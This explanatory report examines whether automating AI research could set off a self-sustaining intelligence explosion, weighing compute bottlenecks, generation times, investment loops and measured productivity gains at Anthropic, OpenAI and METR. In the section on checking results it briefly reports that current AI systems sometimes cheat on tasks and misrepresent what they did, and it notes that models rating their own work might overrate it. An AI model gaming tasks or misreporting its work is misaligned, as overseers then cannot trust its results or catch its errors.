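| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 266 |
| unlimited | 2 | 32 | unlimited |

The middle column corresponds to a case in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold, which is still a very high limit.

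A company that automated its research might get a large share of that gain at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, with an uncertainty of about tenfold either way, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than present models, and that the company would use all these chips for research.

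A more cautious assumption is that automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 while experimental compute stays the same. The next table shows how many months each doubling of software efficiency would then take, using λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, values for which the standard model predicts runaway growth.

| Doubling | Human team only | AI labour, σ = 0.5 | AI labour, σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
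| 2 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 20.9 | 13.8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 18.2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 36.4 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| Total | about 113 | about 74 | about 23 |

Each doubling takes longer than the one before in all three columns, so neither AI workforce produces runaway growth. With the tighter bottleneck (σ = 0.5), automation makes research only about 50% faster, but with the looser one (σ = 0.83), software becomes 32 times as efficient in under two years. Companies would automate gradually, so in practice the jump at the start would be a period of acceleration that later faded.

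Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. The case with σ at 0.83 would fit that description, because the AI workforce completes three doublings in 11 months, while the human team needs four years. An eventual compute bottleneck therefore doesn't rule out an explosion in the looser sense.

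### Whitfill and Wu's opposite results

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. In their model, if σ is above 1, growth runs away whenever λ exceeds β, as in the standard model. If σ is below 1, growth runs away only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, a fixed team of people could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

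The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. In that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies used more of it per employee. A stronger response to prices implies that compute and labour can replace each other more easily.

In the baseline version, which counts raw compute, the estimate of σ is 2.58, so when researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, a shortage of compute would not stop the loop.

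The other version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If a company's research compute and the size of its models both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. In this version, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

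The results differ because the price of raw compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. In both versions, companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. That shift suggests that compute can replace staff if its price was falling, but that companies can't do without it if its price was rising.

Better software could let the feedback loop overcome this problem by reducing the compute each experiment needs, provided that experiments of a fixed size remain informative. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, better algorithms don't help, because they make experiments and final training more efficient by the same factor. The dispute therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and AI might find better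 ways to do so, but the benefits of some methods may be detectable only at full size.

The data cannot settle this because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

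The baseline estimate is also less certain than it looks. Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks give similar results, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Even precise estimates would describe a period when companies chose between human researchers and chips, and might not hold with a thousand times as much labour.

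### What most research compute is for

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Epoch AI calculated the 10% from reports of OpenAI's total spending and its own estimates of what the released models cost to train.

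This implies nine times as much compute for other research as for final training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one third as much. The two ratios may be based on different definitions of training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ, but a change in the ratio over the years would.

The 90% figure shows that companies value experiments highly at present prices, but not how many they would need if they had millions of AI researchers to plan them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. By that estimate, 10% more labour would add about 3% to research effort.

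Labour's share could be decisive even if compute is only a moderate bottleneck. When σ is 1, that share stays constant as labour grows, and growth runs away only if λ/β exceeds 1 divided by the share. With a share of one third, λ/β would have to exceed 3, but the highest central estimate for AI software is 1.89, for language models. On these estimates, runaway growth looks likely if labour and compute are perfect substitutes, but unlikely if σ is in the middle of the disputed range.

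Ho and Whitfill argue in an Epoch AI article that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Using AI agents in place of extra staff could reduce the cost. Companies could also take the even cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from doubling either one alone but much more from doubling both, that would be evidence of a strong bottleneck, although they have no experience of running a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers.

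### Choosing, checking and approving

Human judgement is another input that companies can't quickly increase. Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, with 10 spent choosing the problem, 70 programming and running experiments, 15 checking the results and 5 deciding whether to adopt the change. If AI did the programming and experiments instantly, the project would still take 30 hours, making it about three times as fast. If AI also checked the results instantly, the project would take 15 hours, making it nearly seven times as fast.

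These limits need not last. If the human share of the work halved every year, the maximum speed would double every year. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which automating both software and hardware research can trigger an explosion despite such bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough. But they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

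Choosing what to work on depends on what researchers call taste, and there is some evidence that AI is acquiring it. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison from April 2026 in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Anthropic was testing its own product, and picking a good next step within a project is easier than deciding which projects a laboratory should pursue. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that humans will continue to have better taste than AI.

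As AI does more of the work, checking the results becomes a bigger job. If agents produce ten times as many results, people have to check ten times as many, trust another AI to do it, or leave some unchecked. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and that using AI reliably to oversee other AI is an unsolved problem. A false result that goes undetected could also waste the experiments that build on it.

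Approval differs from the other two because a company could stop requiring it at any time. People may keep the final say over changes for safety reasons long after AI could make the decisions, but competition gives companies a reason to drop this step. Governments could also add delays on purpose. Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, that policymakers consider limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period.

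### Why the generation time matters

Even a loop with enough compute and judgement might never reach a mathematical singularity. In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at some date, but Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. In another equation he offers, ability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they could use one another's results.

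Suppose A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year. A would be 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. Its percentage growth rate would keep rising, but A would be finite on every date. If A instead had the same starting value and initial growth rate, but its rate of increase were proportional to A², it would become infinite in about seven and a half months.

The A log A case is fragile, as Ord acknowledges, because even a slight rise in the difficulty of research could make growth slower than exponential. His more important argument is that AI improves in steps, each taking one generation time. The table compares generations that always take six months with generations that each take half as long as the last.

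| Generation | Finished after, if each takes 6 months | Length if halving | Finished after, if halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 1.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 5 | 30 months | 11 days | 11.6 months |
| 10 | 60 months | 9 hours | 11.99 months |

If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into 12 months. If the length stays fixed at six months, only two fit into a year, and ability would still be finite at the end of that year even if each generation were a million times as able as the last.

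Ord proves that a singularity of this kind requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and ability to grow without limit over the generations. The size of each improvement hardly matters. A system that gained one point of ability in every generation would still become infinitely able in a finite time if each generation took half as long as the one before.

Generation times can approach zero too slowly to produce a singularity. If the nth generation took 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the total time would grow without limit and there would be no singularity. Yet about 270 million generations would be finished within ten years, so a proof that growth stays finite wouldn't guarantee that people could keep up with it.

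### Training runs and other minimum delays

The lower rows of the table show why a literal singularity is unlikely. By the tenth generation, AI would have nine hours to design, train and test its successor, but training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If a generation takes six months and training accounts for three of them, instant research would only halve that time.

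Such delays are easy to overlook in models where progress is continuous. Chan and colleagues calculate that, without bottlenecks, full automation could make software progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Their first doubling takes 4.5 months and the ninth about two weeks. If a new model still took three months to train, each generation would have to be about 64 times better than the last to keep up the two-week pace. Their choice of 1.40 for λ, above its usual maximum of 1, also favors a fast speed-up, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research. With λ at 1 and the same ratio of λ to β, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

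AI companies can shorten the wait between model generations by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by using more efficient methods to train an equally good model in less time. But if a new method halves the compute needed, a company can train the same system in half the time or a better one in the same time, not both. Shortening every generation therefore leaves less room for improvement in each.

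Some loops are already much faster. Ord gives the example of an AI rewriting its own harness, which can take seconds, but he expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change. At the other extreme, a successor to the most advanced machines for printing chips could take decades to design. Experiments also cause delays. A laboratory with enough chips can run a hundred tests at once, but not if each test depends on the result of the last.

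If each generation of AI takes some minimum time to produce, progress would eventually stop accelerating but would continue. Suppose each generation doubles ability, and the generation time falls from six months to three and then to six weeks, where it stays. Ability would grow fourfold a year at the start and 256-fold a year at the end. Ord considers a path like this quite plausible, with steady growth at human speed, a period of acceleration, steady growth at machine speed and finally a plateau. He adds that AI research running at a constant ten times its former speed would produce a decade of progress each year, which could be dangerous even though growth had stopped accelerating.

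### The economic loop

Compute can grow as AI improves. Better AI earns more money to buy chips for training and experiments, which produce better AI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of this with investors' money instead of current revenue, so expected earnings can fund the loop before actual earnings arrive.

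This loop could make the feedback self-sustaining even if the software loop is too weak on its own. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this happens when the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. They estimate that each ECI point raised research productivity by 9%, which gives the software loop a strength of about 0.6. The economic loops would then have to contribute more than 0.4 by providing extra data and more compute for training, experiments and running AI researchers. Nobody has measured those contributions well enough to tell whether they exceed 0.4.

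The economic loop is slower than the software loop because turning money into compute requires factories, power supplies and buildings, which usually take years to complete. Investors can provide the money before revenue arrives, but a chip factory still takes time to build.

Growth in spending faces the same limit as the cost of training runs. If OpenAI's compute budget kept tripling, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI says that the whole industry's capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building compute even faster would require dramatic economic changes. Local opposition to data centres may slow construction further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

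This loop weakens the case for a complete stall, even without any further acceleration. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If experiments were the strictest possible bottleneck but each one kept needing the same amount of compute, research effort could still grow at that rate for as long as the chip stock did. If the compute needed per experiment grew as fast as the chip stock, the number of experiments a company could run would not rise.

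## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much faster a company discovers better AI because it uses AI. Nobody can observe this directly, since no company runs a second laboratory without AI for comparison. Companies and outside researchers measure the code AI writes, the tasks it completes, the productivity of the people who use it, and the overall pace of progress. Code is the easiest of these to count but the weakest evidence of faster discovery. The overall pace of progress is the closest to what they want to measure, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to AI.

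Most of the data come from companies with an interest in the results. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public when it published its best-known figures in June 2026. Large reported gains make an AI company look like a better investment, so its definitions and methods need close reading.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Tom's Hardware reports that 75% of new code at Google was AI-generated and approved by engineers in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn.

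These shares do not measure how much faster anyone works, but Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had written a full 20% of those lines, they would have been writing 1.6 times as much code by hand as before AI, which is hard to believe. Anthropic explains that its tracking misses some of Claude's code and that the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated files. Claude's true share is therefore probably well above 80%.

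Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One reason is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on problems where they could use AI as on problems where they couldn't.

Extra code may also have little value. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). They studied software development in general, and an AI laboratory might use the extra code better. But their result shows that a large increase in code can lead to a much smaller increase in finished software.

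### Tasks that AI completes

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The models have become much better at this kind of work, but Anthropic warns against treating these results as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. Developers have usually already optimized the code for their largest models.

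Anthropic also let agents run a whole research project on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, and the agents reached 97%. But the agents worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

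Other tests of research ability have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, another leading conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that agents can carry out a project competently without producing findings that specialists accept.

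The evidence that AI is acquiring research judgement is also weaker than it first appears. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview's suggestions beat the human choice 64% of the time, but Anthropic chose the 129 moments tested because the researcher was about to take a detour. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the answers, and it could see how each session had turned out. The rise in the win rate from 51% to 64% in five months is evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that Claude generally makes better research decisions than people.

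OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. People had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

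This example shows how an agent's success rate affects a researcher's productivity. Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks that would each take three hours by hand. Giving a task to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and the researcher has to do every failed task by hand. The middle two rows use the success rates OpenAI reported for two- to four-hour tasks in March and October 2026.

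| Agent's success rate | Researcher's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 300 hours | – |
| 23% | 281 hours | 1.1 times |
| 46% | 212 hours | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 80 hours | 3.8 times |

At a 23% success rate, the agent saves barely more time than it takes to check its work. Once it becomes fairly reliable, further improvements save much more time. Early data can therefore make AI look almost useless for research shortly before it becomes very useful. At every success rate, researchers would gain more if they could predict which tasks the agent would fail, and less if they overlooked its mistakes.

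### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic publishes an index that classifies all its AI research and development by how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

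Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5, where AI would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use by itself.

Anthropic produced the index by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to assess AI-generated work carries risks. A model might overrate its own contribution, or misjudge how closely a person directed a task when much of the direction was not written down.

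Even an accurate index would not measure how much AI speeds up the work. If 26% of the work needed no human time and the rest took as long as before, staff would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The total gain is probably larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work, but the index does not show by how much.

The number of agents is similarly hard to interpret. In August, about 30,000 were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers, so 30,000 agents as good as people would have multiplied the research workforce several times. But agents still need human direction and correction, which suggests that the average agent contributes much less than a person.

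### How much more researchers produce

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which matters because people also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so counting them as time saved would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

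Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat below four times, partly because of METR's trial. METR randomly chose which problems the developers could use AI on and compared how long the work took. AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They were using early-2025 tools, and Kwa (2026) attributes part of the effect to their inexperience with AI, so the slowdown is a poor guide to 2026. But the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

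METR later found that it could no longer measure the gain with such a trial, because developers preferred to keep using AI. It surveyed engineers and researchers instead, and they reported producing about twice as much with AI. That is well below the fourfold estimate at Anthropic. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates, and the difference could reflect Anthropic's access to better models, the kinds of work people did or the wording of the questions.

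METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it. METR notes that its review covered models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, so its conclusion does not extend to Mythos Preview.

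### From code to research output

Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, tried to estimate researchers' productivity from what they produced instead of how productive they believed they were. He assumed that they spent half their time coding before AI, and that 1% more code adds 0.5% to their research output. Eight times as much code would then multiply research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8, even if AI helps with nothing else.

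The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work, such as planning and writing. The table shows what would have to be true in each case for code output to rise eightfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
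| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend most of the time they save on that other work, so only an enormous speed-up in coding could produce eight times as much code. Such a speed-up would also free a great deal of time. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out at an eightfold increase, but not at a much larger or smaller one.

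The same reasoning appears to rule out a strict bottleneck. Suppose every research result required fixed amounts of code and other work, each taking half the time. Even if coding became instant, researchers would have only twice as much time for the other work, so they could produce at most twice as many results and would need at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code means researchers either found good uses for the extra code or produced a lot they didn't need.

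Kwa's calculation assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, which he admits is doubtful. People may write extra code because AI makes it easy and fun. A reader of Kwa's note described testing more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. If AI research works the same way, output could rise much less than 2.8-fold.

If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as human code and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. His overall guess is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. This figure is more credible for early 2026 than the staff's own fourfold estimate because it starts from something Anthropic counted, but it still depends heavily on the assumed value of the extra code.

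### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 60 hours of the work ten times faster while the other 40 stay the same. The project now takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours, so it goes about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did those 60 hours of work instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

As Claude began to write more code at Anthropic, people could not review it quickly enough, and review became a new bottleneck. The company now uses an automated reviewer to check every proposed change. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is useful, but a company that relied on it alone would have missed the other two-thirds.

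Progress also speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because research requires compute as well as labour. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the overall pace is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, making researchers 2.2 times as productive would multiply the pace by 2.2^0.55, or about 1.5. A tenfold speed-up of most of a researcher's work would therefore make the laboratory progress only about 50% faster.

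The weight on labour is uncertain. Setting it equal to labour's estimated share of development costs would make it one third. The table applies both weights to the example and to the two estimates for Anthropic, holding compute constant.

| Researcher productivity | Overall pace, labour weight 0.55 | Overall pace, labour weight one third |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times (example) | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
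| 2.5 times (Kwa) | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |

To double the overall pace, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive under the higher weight and eight times as productive under the lower one. The gains in the middle column of the table are large by ordinary standards under either weight. A laboratory that progressed 1.7 times as fast would do in seven months what used to take a year.

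### The overall pace

In April 2026, Anthropic estimated the total effect in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It judged the acceleration to be "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall progress. Most of the benefit was in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic's code output had already increased greatly by then, so this is strong evidence that eightfold code output did not bring anything close to eightfold progress.

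The statement is hard to check because Anthropic has not published its method. Kwa points out that Anthropic has a commercial reason to report large gains, but also a reason to avoid finding a doubling, because the company uses a doubling as a threshold. Still, Anthropic's estimate agrees fairly well with Kwa's. If researchers had become 2.5 times as productive, the overall pace would have risen by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7.

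METR's November 2026 assessment is more recent and more independent. METR attributed most of the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's internal capability index to AI. If "most" means between half and all of the extra growth, progress without AI's help would have been 1 to 1.45 times as fast as before. AI therefore sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.9. That range doesn't account for the statistical uncertainty in the 1.9 figure or for any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

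Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. Still, an outside organisation with access to internal data found an acceleration roughly as large as the productivity estimates imply.

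There is less evidence from OpenAI. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam read the company's results on real research tasks as flat, which would count against an acceleration there. He wrote in September, and OpenAI's October figures show a doubled success rate, which is hard to reconcile with his reading. But those figures do not show whether the company was discovering better algorithms any faster.

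The best estimate is that AI was making research at Anthropic roughly 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast by autumn 2026. No comparable estimate exists for the rest of the industry. A gain of this size is compatible with a loop that is still too weak to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues found the loop too weak, with a return of about 9% per index point against the required 15%. Chan and colleagues also conclude that gains have not reached the necessary level but are probably approaching it. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, among them Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's June article.

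### What 25 researchers expected

People inside and outside the leading AI companies have different beliefs about the feedback loop in AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profit organisations.

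Only two of the 25 people interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, and 20 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limits on compute and five mentioned limits on data. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find having ideas harder. Two thought the difficult part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since generating many ideas is easy.

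Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected fundamental obstacles that only new concepts could overcome. Company researchers said they had seen firsthand how quickly AI was improving and how often earlier objections had failed. Other participants suggested that company researchers are more optimistic because believers are more likely to join these companies and because the companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate. One participant said that people who raise such ideas in academia risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

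The numbers do not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues sought people who had worked on or thought about the subject, and only about one in seven of the 182 they invited took part. One researcher categorised the themes, and Claude helped classify participants' positions. The definition of an intelligence explosion that participants heard required only exponential growth that eventually continued without people, so someone could think an explosion possible without expecting faster-than-exponential growth.

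All the interviews took place before the 2026 models were released, so they don't cover researchers' views of that year's gains. But one participant proposed watching for the point at which AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive, which gives a standard for judging those gains. In March 2026, even Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them less than five times as productive.

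## What evidence would show whether an explosion is likely by a given date

A singularity is plausible if there is a mechanism that could work and no evidence rules it out. Judging whether one is likely by 2030 also requires estimating when AI will take over AI research, whether the feedback loop will then sustain itself, how long the rise in AI capability will take, and whether companies or governments will stop it.

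In September 2026, Chan and colleagues argued mainly that an intelligence explosion is plausible. They define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and they find that a coherent path to one fits the existing evidence. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for deep learning, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They expect AI to automate much more of AI research within a few years, but they give neither a date nor a probability for the explosion itself. The only date they mention is for an earlier step, with some tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

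### Four estimates behind one date

The percentages in this table are invented. Each assumes a "yes" to the questions above it.

| Question | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI take over AI research early enough? | 50% | 90% |
| Does the loop sustain itself? | 60% | 60% |
| Does the rise finish in time? | 60% | 95% |
| Does nobody stop it? | 70% | 60% |
| All four | 13% | 31% |

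Someone with these numbers thinks the loop would probably sustain itself, yet gives an explosion by 2030 only a 13% chance. The answers also depend on one another. If the same discoveries would both bring automation early and make the rise fast, multiplying four separate guesses would give too low a probability.

The longer progress takes to speed up after automation, the earlier companies would have to automate their research for an explosion to happen by a given date. In Chan and colleagues' calculation without bottlenecks, a tenfold pace comes about a year and a half after full automation. If so, companies would have to fully automate their research by mid-2029 to reach that pace by the end of 2030.

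The mid-2028 extrapolation depends on how quickly METR's time horizons double. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of about three months. The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and is based on 2,000 working hours a year.

| Doubling time | Time horizon in June 2028 |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 7,700 hours, or nearly four years |
| 4 months | 1,500 hours, or about nine months |
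| 7 months | 190 hours, or just over a month |

These are horizons at a 50% success rate on benchmark tasks. Naam estimates that on real research tasks, AI at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time when the work would take a person about 16 minutes, and AI at Google when it would take nine. Going from 16 minutes to a month's work takes more than nine doublings. At one doubling every four months, AI would get there in late 2029, and Naam finds that OpenAI's figure has been growing more slowly than that. His higher success threshold explains part of the difference, but the choice of measure alone can move the date by more than a year.

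### Observations that would change the estimate

Each of these observations tests a different claim in the argument for an explosion.

| Observation | Claim it tests | Raises the probability | Lowers the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress while compute is flat | Software can drive its own progress | Growth in efficiency speeds up | Growth in efficiency fades |
| Research productivity per ECI point | Better AI helps research enough | Gains above about 15% | Gains near 9% or falling |
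| Time between AI generations | Each improvement comes sooner than the last | Equally large steps at shrinking intervals | Intervals stop shrinking |
| Trials that vary labour and compute | AI labour can make up for scarce compute | Ten times the labour brings several times the progress | It brings less than twice the progress |
| Work that is hard to check | AI can take over all of AI research | Gains keep up with those in programming | Scores stay flat over several generations of models |

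No company has held compute constant while AI did much of its research, so the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of growing inputs. The same problem affects the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. A company could learn more by freezing one research group's staff and compute for a year. If efficiency in that group's area had tripled the year before and quadrupled during the freeze, that would be strong evidence for the software loop, provided the faster progress did not come from other groups' discoveries.

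Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a 15% rise in research productivity per ECI point, is hard to test with surveys. To meet it, switching to a model that scores five points higher has to double research productivity. At the 9% rate they estimated from past gains, productivity would rise by 54%. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. If the whole company's research productivity really doubled between models less than five points apart, the loop would be over the threshold. But Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

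To show that generations were getting shorter, a company would need a series of comparable improvements in which each model substantially helped build the next. Generation times are easy to confuse with release dates. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. Those intervals are short, but training runs can overlap, and a model finished in September can hardly have contributed much to one finished in October.

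Trials that vary labour or compute must vary them by a large factor to be informative. With fixed compute and equal weights, doubling the labour makes progress 1.33 times as fast if labour is a poor substitute for compute (σ = 0.5) and 1.46 times as fast if it is a good one (σ = 2). Those results would be hard to tell apart in a real laboratory. With ten times the labour, which a company could supply by running more AI agents, progress would be 1.8 times as fast in the first case and 4.3 times as fast in the second. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

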